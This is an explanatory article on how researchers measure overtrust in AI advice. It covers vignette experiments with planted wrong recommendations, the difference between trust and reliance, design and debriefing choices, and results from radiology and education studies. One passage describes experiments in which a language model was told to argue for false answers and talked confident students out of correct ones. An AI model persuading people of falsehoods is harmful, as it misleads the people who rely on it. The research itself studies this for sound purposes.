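# Measuring overtrust in AI advice: vignette experiments, planted errors and reliability ratings

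## What is overtrust in AI advice, and why plant errors to find it?

Overtrust in AI advice means trusting an artificial intelligence (AI) system more than its reliability warrants. For example, a doctor overtrusts a diagnostic program if she believes it is almost never wrong when it is wrong in one case out of five. To look for overtrust, researchers commonly write short cases, or vignettes, which are usually fictional, and attach to each a recommendation that comes, or seems to come, from an AI. Some of the recommendations are deliberately wrong, and these are called planted errors. Participants decide each case, and many researchers also ask them how accurate or dependable the AI seemed, which gives a reliability rating. The method is most common in medicine, but researchers also use it to study grading, investment and general reasoning.

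### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The experiments make sense only if trust is kept separate from reliance, though everyday speech treats them as much the same. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a much-used review of how people deal with automated systems, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on the advice. Lee and See connect the two with a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the act. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload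 and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

Definitions of trust vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people choose between AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. It still distinguishes trust from reliance, which it treats as acting on the advice, and notes earlier findings that people may accept advice from a system they have reservations about.

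Suppose a driver's dashboard computer has raised false alarms before. One evening it displays a warning that the engine has no oil pressure and that she should stop at once, but the ordinary gauges look normal. She suspects another false alarm. Still, the street is safe, stopping would take only ten minutes, and a ruined engine would cost thousands, so she pulls over. She follows the computer's advice even though she trusts it very little. In *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka put nearly this scenario to 69 students and varied the stated reliability of both the computer and the gauges. In a safe neighbourhood, the students leaned towards stopping when either source advised it, even if that source was the less reliable of the two. In a dangerous neighbourhood, they showed no such leaning. The consequences of a mistake influenced their choices, so their opinion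 of the computer explains only part of what they did.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can be too high or too low. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI explanations, gives this as one common definition but warns that the literature has not settled on one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also discusses a stricter definition, under which people must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, so a lucky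 guess would not count.

A person overtrusts a system when their general opinion of it is higher than its record over many cases justifies. Overreliance happens in a single case, so it does not prove overtrust. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI about a patient with chest pain. Her hospital has told her that the system diagnoses better than the average heart specialist. It gives a 76% likelihood to condition A, which broadly fits the symptoms, and she treats for A. The patient turns out to have a rarer condition for which that treatment is dangerous. She relied on wrong advice, but her opinion of the system may still have been accurate. Following wrong advice counts against someone's judgement only if the case contained something that would have let a careful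 person catch the error.

Automation bias is a proposed explanation for such errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues: people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they accept the machine's output instead of checking for themselves. The definition covers commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Planting a wrong recommendation tests for commission errors, and leaving out a warning the machine should have given tests for omission errors.

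### What agreement hides

Suppose three doctors each look at ten photographs of skin marks and decide whether to refer each patient to a specialist. An AI recommends a decision for each photograph, and it is right about eight and wrong about two. Anna studies every picture, follows the eight right recommendations and rejects the two wrong ones. Ben also studies the pictures but judges them badly, so he follows both wrong recommendations and rejects two of the right ones. Carla accepts all ten recommendations without opening a picture.

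| | The AI is right (8 cases) | The AI is wrong (2 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows the advice** | Appropriate reliance: Anna 8, Ben 6, Carla 8 | Overreliance: Anna 0, Ben 2, Carla 2 |
| **Doctor rejects the advice** | Underreliance: Anna 0, Ben 2, Carla 0 | Appropriate reliance: Anna 2, Ben 0, Carla 0 |

Anna and Ben have the same agreement rate, eight cases out of ten, although Anna made no mistakes and Ben made four. Anna and Carla gave the same answers in all eight cases where the AI was right, although Anna used her medical judgement and Carla simply accepted every recommendation. Their answers differed only in the two cases where the AI was wrong. Carla got eight cases right only because the AI did.

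The cases where the advice is wrong are not enough by themselves either. A fourth doctor who rejected every recommendation would catch both errors but get the other eight patients wrong, so researchers need both columns of the table. A doctor who agrees with a wrong recommendation may also have held that view before seeing it, in which case the advice did not mislead her.

Published experiments run into the same difficulty. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and 16 reported how often the final decision was correct. The reviewers point out that neither figure shows whether people relied on the AI when they should have. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows what an overall figure can conceal. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in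 another. But the explanations did not make participants measurably better at catching errors. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

### Why researchers do not wait for real errors

Researchers plant errors partly because a real AI may make too few of them during a study. Suppose a system is right 94% of the time and each participant sees ten cases. If the errors fall at random, about 54% of participants will never see one, so their results can't show whether they rely on the AI too much.

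Measuring overtrust also requires knowing whether the advice was right, and in ordinary work nobody may know that for months, or ever. The errors that are discovered are a skewed sample, because an error that a user caught is more likely to leave a trace than one that everybody accepted. Naturally occurring errors can still be useful where someone has later established the right answer, and unlike vignettes, they can involve real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases.

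They do not make it easy to compare clinicians, though, because one may have met an obvious mistake on a quiet morning and another a subtle one at the end of a night shift. When researchers plant the errors, everyone faces the same mistakes. The researchers also know the right answer in advance and control how much evidence against the advice each case contains.

Skitka's main experiment shows why this control is useful. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail but that their gauges and map were always accurate, so the correct response to a wrong instruction was clearly to trust the gauges. On average, these students followed 3.92 of the six wrong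 instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

Afterwards the students estimated that the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. In Lee and See's terms they trusted the aid too little, yet they still followed most of its mistakes. A questionnaire alone would have been misleading about this group. Ratings and behaviour are sometimes closer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice.

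### From cockpits to chatbots

Concern about overtrust began with automated transport. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Simulator experiments in the 1990s reproduced that failure in the laboratory. They also showed why automated aids were worth keeping. Skitka's students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with the aid and about 84 without it, though the aid also created a new kind of mistake. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency, one part of the problem, arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

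Skitka's report also contains early written-scenario studies. Besides the car, students imagined an aircraft with a failing engine and an overheating nuclear reactor. In each story the computer and the gauges disagreed, and each question stated how reliable both were. The bias towards the computer disappeared. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages in the three studies were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that the simulator pilots had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and dismissing them. A written case that presents all the evidence may therefore prevent the very lapse it is meant to detect. The result is also limited, because people at work seldom have a precise reliability figure for every source.

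Medical researchers took up the subject as hospitals adopted computerised decision support, software that suggests diagnoses or warns about prescriptions. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that such software usually improves performance, but that researchers often overlook the new errors it can introduce. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for nine patients described in writing, using a simulated prescribing system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compares the students' mistakes with correct alerts, planted incorrect alerts and no alerts. Researchers now use much the same design to study advice from AI image readers and chatbots. Unlike a cockpit aid that named a button, a language model can, however, give a fluent argument for the diagnosis it suggests.

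### Why it matters whether people catch errors

Many plans for using AI safely depend on a person who checks its output. European Union data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. Carla has the authority and presumably the competence, but she provides no protection when she clicks "accept" ten times. *In Search of Verifiability* makes a similar point about AI explanations, arguing that if they induce blind trust, it is naive to think that the human is overseeing anything.

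Telling people to check may not be enough. In another simulator experiment, Skitka compared students working alone with students in pairs, told some they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the aid's messages for half of the crews. None of this reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand lowered the average number followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on the events they missed when the aid gave no message.

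Limited evidence from current medical AI points the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists mandatory human oversight among the most often proposed safeguards. It describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestions were incorrect, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that these findings come from single studies or limited designs, so they do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

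## How is a vignette experiment with planted errors built?

To test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers choose a decision, write cases that require it, determine the right answers and write advice that is sometimes wrong. They then decide who sees which advice, what to record and what to tell participants afterwards. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an early and fairly simple experiment of this kind with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, and the advice was wrong for two of them.

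### The decision and the cases

The decision in the vignette needs a right answer, and participants need enough skill to find it without the AI. In their guide for management researchers, *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, Aguinis and Bradley (2014) advise choosing situations familiar to participants, because people may respond artificially to unfamiliar ones. Gaube and colleagues asked radiologists and other physicians to make diagnoses from chest X-rays, which the radiologists do for a living and the other physicians do often. Researchers who can't recruit professionals can use an everyday task. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, participants judged from photographs and a list of details whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable.

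Vignette experiments are poorly suited to some decisions. Aguinis and Bradley give the example of company mergers, where the stakes are so high that people are unlikely to respond to a hypothetical case as they would to a real one.

Gaube and colleagues took real X-rays from a public database and added a short clinical history to each. Three radiologists proposed candidate cases, and a senior radiologist helped choose the final eight. Some of these cases tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the very top of the lungs. Physicians could open each X-ray in a viewer, zoom in and adjust the contrast. The evidence against a wrong diagnosis was available, but physicians had to look for it, unlike in Skitka's written scenarios.

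Gaube and colleagues used only eight cases because they wanted enough physicians to finish, and they told participants to expect 10 to 15 minutes. With so few cases, one unusual case can affect the overall result a good deal, but longer studies tire people out. In *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*, Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues (2008) reviewed 30 studies and cited rules of thumb of six to eight pieces of information per case and at most 20 cases, though they warned that there is little rigorous evidence for a maximum number of cases.

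### The right answer and the wrong advice

To plant an error, researchers need to know the right answer. Bachmann and colleagues found that only six of the 30 studies they examined compared doctors' decisions with an outside standard, such as a guideline or the results of a clinical study. The other studies could show that doctors disagreed, but not which of them were wrong.

Most researchers ask experts to set the answer key, but even experts disagree. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) wrote classroom scenarios for 240 trainee teachers, who had to pick both a teaching plan and the reason for it. Seven experts judged each answer independently. Yan prioritised a scenario for revision if fewer than 80% of the experts agreed on the plan or the reason, or if one expert found another answer equally defensible.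 Yan still describes the key as the panel's judgement, not the only correct way to handle the classroom.

The wrong advice has to be believable. If it recommends something absurd, the experiment tests only whether people are reading. The wrong advice should also match the right advice in length and tone, or participants may spot the errors by their style. For each wrong diagnosis, Gaube and colleagues wrote a set of plausible X-ray findings that would support it. They then asked six more radiologists to check that both the right and the wrong advice were credible.

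In one of Yan's scenarios, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes, finishes her work and takes part in other ways. The wrong recommendation is to call on students at random, based on the assumption that her silence shows a lack of engagement. A trainee who reads the whole scenario has enough information to reject this advice, although it sounds professional. On a five-point scale, Yan's experts gave the wrong recommendations average ratings of 4.36 for how wrong they were, 4.31 for how plausible they looked and 4.16 for how well their language matched that of the right versions.

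Researchers then try out the materials. Bianchini, Pereira and colleagues recommend a pretest, in which colleagues look for confusing wording, followed by a pilot with a few people from the target population (*Surveys in clinical research*, 2026). Yan interviewed eight students about how they understood the scenarios and then ran a pilot with 48. In their reporting guideline for vignette experiments in healthcare, Hillen, Visser and colleagues ask researchers to describe such tests, give the word count or reading time of written cases, and report whether participants found the cases realistic (*Development of GROVE*, 2025). Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt found that few of the 21 healthcare studies they reviewed had evaluated how credible their vignettes were (*The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, 2021).

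### Simulated or real AI

Human experts wrote all of the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. Some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The descriptions were otherwise nearly identical, and both included the claim that the source had a track record on par with experts in the field, which gave physicians some reason to accept even a wrong diagnosis.

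Simulated advice gives researchers full control over the errors, but invented errors may not resemble the ones a real system makes. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, avoided this problem by using a real system that a pet healthcare company was considering for its clinics. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs, looking for 33 possible findings in each. Because the researchers planted no errors, they had to identify the system's mistakes by comparing its output with labels from 10 to 13 radiologists. Those radiologists often disagreed, partly because the researchers had chosen difficult images, so some of the system's "errors" were debatable.

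Researchers also lose control over which cases contain errors when they use a live chatbot, because its advice can depend on what the participant writes. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of clinicians working with an AI on diagnoses, some clinicians gave the AI their own three suggestions before it answered. In a sample of 58 cases, all three suggestions reappeared in the AI's answer 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered independently. A clinician who starts with a wrong idea may therefore get it back as advice.

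As a compromise, Yan drafted the recommendations with GPT-4, edited them, and showed the same text to every participant assigned to a given version. Yan did not keep the exact prompt, so other researchers can't repeat the drafting step.

### Who sees which advice

Varying which cases come with wrong advice across participants helps separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case. If every physician got wrong advice on the same two X-rays and many misdiagnosed both, the advice may have misled them, or the X-rays may simply be hard. Gaube and colleagues therefore randomly chose, for each physician, which six cases came with right advice and which two with wrong advice. They could then compare physicians who saw the same X-ray with different advice. A simpler method is to prepare two versions of the survey, so that every case with right advice in one version has wrong advice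 in the other.

Researchers also choose whether each person sees both right and wrong advice. Showing both requires fewer participants and reveals whether a given person can tell good advice from bad. But someone who notices one error may become suspicious of all later advice, so the number and order of errors matter. Giving some people only right advice and others only wrong advice avoids this problem. However, Aguinis and Bradley discourage designs in which each person reads only one case, because participants then have nothing to compare it with.

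Gaube and colleagues combined the two approaches. Every physician saw both right and wrong advice, but all the advice a physician saw was labeled as coming from the same source, either an AI or a human. The researchers worried that physicians who saw both labels would adjust their ratings to fit their existing views about AI.

When one person answers several cases, the answers are related, since a doctor who is careless on one case is likely to be careless on others. The 265 physicians gave about 2,120 diagnoses, but these carry less information than one diagnosis each from 2,120 people. Gaube and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics. Bachmann and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 studies they examined did not. Failing to allow for it can make a chance difference look like a real one.

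### One answer or two

Gaube and colleagues used a one-stage design, in which physicians saw the advice along with the case and answered once, so the researchers couldn't tell which physicians the wrong advice had misled and which would have erred anyway.

In a two-stage design, participants answer, see the advice, then answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, is a typical example. Participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, make a final prediction and rate their confidence again. If someone moves from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, the advice is the most likely cause.

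Asking for a first answer can change the final one, because people may feel committed to what they have already said. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning their radiologists to a one-stage or a two-stage procedure. Those who gave a first answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their first diagnosis. They also rated the AI as less useful. They did not take noticeably longer than the other group.

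Yan's results are more favourable to answering first. One group recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and another saw the recommendation from the start. The second group also answered twice, with a neutral review in between, so both groups had a chance to reconsider. When the recommendation was wrong, the odds of a fully correct final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that answered first. When the recommendation was right, the group that answered first did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds to a 13% increase, so they are only weak evidence that answering first does no harm.

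In both experiments, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less. A two-stage experiment will therefore probably underestimate overreliance in a workplace where the AI's answer is already on the screen when the worker opens the case. Its results should apply better to workplaces where people must record their own view first.

A variation appears in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition they saw the AI's advice only if their first answer disagreed with it. This avoids showing advice that only confirms their answer, but it also means that any advice they see reveals that the AI disagrees.

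### Recording answers and checking attention

For each patient, Gaube and colleagues asked four questions about the quality of the advice, including how much the physician trusted its source. They also asked for a diagnosis and the physician's confidence in it. They scored the diagnosis by whether the physician accepted the advice. When the advice was wrong, they counted a physician who rejected it as correct even if her own diagnosis was also wrong. In those cases, the accuracy score therefore measures how often physicians rejected the advice.

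Online participants may misunderstand the task or click through without reading, so researchers add checks. Fogliato and colleagues required their radiologists to answer all ten questions on a test correctly before starting. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants had to pick out the features that the AI highlighted. Other researchers drop people who finish implausibly fast or who can't recall what kind of AI the case described.

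Such checks can remove many people. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes an experiment that began with 850 respondents and kept 570. It excluded 53 people for their speed, 38 for failing attention checks and 189 for failing questions about what they had been shown.

Strict attention checks can also hide the overreliance a study is trying to measure. Carla, the doctor who accepted all ten recommendations without opening a picture, would probably fail such a check, and dropping her would make the remaining doctors look more careful than the whole group was. Researchers can guard against this by reporting results with and without exclusions, as Yan did. Among all participants in the two AI groups whose answers were available, the benefit of answering first was only slightly smaller, with odds 1.8 times as high instead of 1.9.

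### What Gaube and colleagues found

Both groups of physicians did better with right advice than with wrong advice, by about 40 percentage points for the radiologists and 38 for the others. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. Everyone saw two wrong diagnoses, so the radiologists must have accepted wrong advice about half the time and the other physicians about 62% of the time.

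The AI label had no detectable effect on the diagnoses, but the radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it came from an AI. The other physicians' ratings showed no clear difference.

The effect of wrong advice also varied from case to case. In one case, both groups did fairly well even when the advice was wrong. In two cases that exploited the known blind spots, wrong advice reduced performance much more. If Gaube and colleagues had planted only obvious errors, the same physicians would have seemed more careful. An acceptance rate of 50% therefore describes these physicians with these errors, not how much radiologists overtrust AI in general. Aguinis and Bradley recommend publishing vignettes in full, which lets readers judge how hard the errors were to catch.

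### Letting a language model write the cases

Language models have made cases easier to produce. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. Two radiologists specified each patient's age, menopausal status and type of lesion. The model then wrote a medical history, a description of the scan and an estimated risk of cancer. The radiologists reviewed every case together and corrected it where necessary.

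Five of the cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant, and each had two versions. In one, the AI's risk estimate was in line with the radiologists' opinion. In the other, it differed by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a report describing a malignant lesion might come with a low estimated risk. Twenty radiology residents, ten in their first three years of training and ten in their fourth or fifth, saw one version of each case. They classified the lesion, recommended a next step such as a biopsy, and rated their confidence in the AI's estimate.

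| | Correct next step, right estimate | Correct next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **All residents** | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| **Early-stage residents** | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| **Advanced residents** | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents scored much lower when the estimate was wrong, while the advanced residents' scores hardly changed. On malignant cases, the early-stage residents' score fell from 92% to 48%, which in real patients could mean missed cancers.

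However, the sample is very small. Each of those last two percentages is based on 25 answers from ten people. The researchers couldn't randomly assign residents to a level of training, so the groups may differ in other ways. Lack of knowledge may also explain part of the result, since early-stage residents classified only 44% of malignant lesions correctly even when the AI's estimate was right.

Residents read descriptions of scans instead of viewing images, so the study did not test whether they could spot a lesion themselves. Two radiologists decided the correct answers together, and because the patients were fictional, there were no biopsy results to check those answers against. Writing vignettes with a language model saves time, but independent experts still need to check the answers.

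### Deception and debriefing

Planting errors usually involves some deception. CHEST-AI did not write the advice that physicians read under its name, and the track records given for CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson were made up. Using real AI output avoids the false label, but researchers may still withhold which advice is wrong. Sheringham and colleagues point out that few people will volunteer behaviour they recognise as poor, so participants who are told a study's purpose may give biased answers. If Gaube and colleagues had told the physicians that two of the eight diagnoses were wrong, the physicians would have looked for the errors.

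Participants therefore consent without knowing everything. Gaube and colleagues told physicians how long the survey would take, that it was anonymous and that they could stop at any time. The ethics board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exempted the study from full review. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics committee and informed consent from the residents. Neither team reports debriefing participants, that is, explaining afterwards what was false and why.

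Debriefing matters more when the false content is medical. A first-year resident who accepts a falsely low risk estimate for a suspicious lesion, and is never corrected, may remember the wrong lesson when she sees a real patient. She needs the correct answer for each case and the evidence for it, because if she is told only that some of the advice was wrong, she may doubt the advice that was right.

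Participants who learn the answers straight away may tell colleagues who have yet to take part. But if the researchers wait until everyone has finished, they may be unable to reach people who answered anonymously. Explaining the errors on the last page of the survey reaches everyone who completes it, but not those who quit halfway, who may already have read several wrong recommendations. After a study within one hospital, the researchers can also send the corrected cases to the whole department.

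## How many errors should be planted, and in what order?

The same participants can look careful or careless depending on what share of the advice is wrong, how easy each error is to spot, when the errors appear, and what participants learn about the AI's accuracy. Researchers make very different choices. Gaube and colleagues made two of eight recommendations wrong, while Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made half of theirs wrong, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

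### The share of wrong advice

Only wrong recommendations can reveal overreliance, so an experiment with few of them needs many participants. Suppose a warning lowers the rate at which people follow wrong advice from 40% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers need about 350 answers to wrong advice from people who saw the warning and another 350 from people who didn't. If each person decides 20 cases, the number of people needed depends on how many of the 20 recommendations are wrong.

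| Wrong recommendations out of 20 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 350 |
| 2 | about 175 |
| 5 | about 70 |
| 10 | about 35 |

These invented figures make designs with many errors look better than they are, because they treat ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people. The difference is still large, and it matters because researchers can recruit 70 radiologists with some effort but rarely 700.

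If researchers plant many errors, participants may notice them and change how they treat the AI. Suppose participants follow half of all wrong recommendations until they have caught two, then become wary and follow only one in five. With two planted errors, researchers will measure 50% overreliance. With ten, the same people will follow about 32% of the errors on average. The lower figure combines behaviour from before and after participants became wary. Researchers can partly separate the two by reporting results for each error in the order participants met it, but the first two errors in a ten-error experiment give no more data than a two-error experiment would.

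A high share of errors also makes the experiment less like work with a good system and changes which strategy is best. Accepting every recommendation is reasonable when one in 20 is wrong, but reckless when half are. If the real system errs once in 20 cases, an experiment with ten errors in 20 tests people on a much less reliable system than the one they will use.

How much this matters depends on whether people become wary as errors accumulate. The evidence suggests that they do mainly when someone tells them the right answers.

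### Whether participants learn the right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant's language model which answer to argue for.

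In the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. To test the effect of this record, the researchers had the assistant always argue against the participant's original answer in the fifth conversation, and counted how often participants switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the final question, they adopted the assistant's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. These rates are high partly because each student had been very unsure about their final question. Jones and colleagues estimated that students would have switched about 40% of the time by chance alone.

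Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. The assistant that had been wrong four times out of four averaged 2.5, although students had just followed it on 61% of final questions. The researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer on the final question for about half of these students, so following it was sometimes correct. But the students couldn't know that, and four errors in a row were a good reason to keep their own answer.

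The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who did not learn the right answers. The assistant's record now made no difference. Students adopted its final answer 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

Because the researchers had run these two experiments at different times, they could not be sure that feedback explained the contrast. In the third experiment, they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the final test harsher by having each student discuss the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, while the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Every switch was therefore a case of overreliance. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer.

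| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, no feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **One-line message, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **One-line message, no feedback** | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students in the conversation groups followed the helpful assistant far more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful assistant and 48% the unhelpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback made students warier of the unhelpful assistant, but after it had confirmed that the helpful assistant was right four times, two-thirds of students let that assistant talk them out of a correct answer they had been sure of, compared with 38% of those who had received the same good advice without feedback.

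In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either an AI or another participant, always with feedback. They adopted the AI's final answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had any record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in such assistants starts high and is lost more than it is gained. A perfect record may still increase adoption, which rose from 74% to 90% when they compared only situations in which the AI's advice was equally likely to be true, though they had not planned this comparison in advance.

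These results weaken the case against planting many errors. The students who received no feedback saw up to four wrong arguments in a row and were no warier afterwards. If researchers withhold the right answers until the end, they can probably plant more errors without making participants suspicious. But Jones and colleagues tested this only with students, who had five short conversations and earned nothing for accuracy. The finding will not hold for errors so obvious that participants notice them without feedback.

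Participants should also get about as much feedback as they would on the job. A programmer finds out within seconds that the suggested code doesn't run, while a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result and never learn the outcome for many patients. Revealing the answer after every case may be a fair test for the programmer, but it will probably make the radiologist look better at detecting a bad system than she would be at work.

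### How easy each error is to spot

Errors are harder to catch when people know little about the question. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and compared how often the AI persuaded people of true answers and of false ones. Among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, the two rates were about equal, with an estimated difference of one percentage point. Among people who were 90% confident, the AI persuaded them of true answers about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. Researchers who plant errors in questions that participants barely understand should therefore expect high overreliance, whatever the participants think of AI.

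An error that misleads a beginner may be obvious to an expert. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, with and without an AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the false mark. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, researchers who test their planted errors on senior colleagues may wrongly conclude that the errors are too easy for trainees.

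Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used errors that anyone could catch. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and diagnosed a fictitious disease according to whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which contained 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones should be about equally hard, and participants misclassified only 5% to 7% of those when the advice was right. When the advice on the 40/60 samples was wrong, participants who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29%. This suggests that people who can do a task almost perfectly will still follow some visibly wrong advice.

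Vicente and Matute also planted their errors in a pattern, making the AI fail on one kind of sample every time. This is realistic, since real systems often fail in patterns too, but it lets a participant who works out the pattern catch all the remaining errors, which would be impossible if the errors were random.

Researchers who use a live language model have less control over how convincing an error is. Jones and colleagues found that the model abandoned its assigned answer in 8.0% of conversations when told to defend a false one, but in only one of 1,467 conversations when the answer was true. One false claim, about how fast a sourdough starter grows, was so hard to defend that the model abandoned it 54% of the time. Participants who initially disagreed with the model adopted its assigned answer only 8% of the time when the model abandoned that answer, compared with 71% when it didn't.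 Researchers who plant errors this way need to read the transcripts, because a participant can't be credited with resisting an error that the AI took back.

It helps to plant errors of varying difficulty and report the result for each. An average follow rate of 40% could mean that people followed each error 40% of the time, or that they caught all the easy ones and missed nearly all the hard ones. A hospital would respond differently to the second finding, for instance by looking for ways to help staff check the kinds of image on which they missed errors.

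### The order of right and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

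| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested a higher category than the correct one. In practice, such a mistake could send a healthy woman for further tests.

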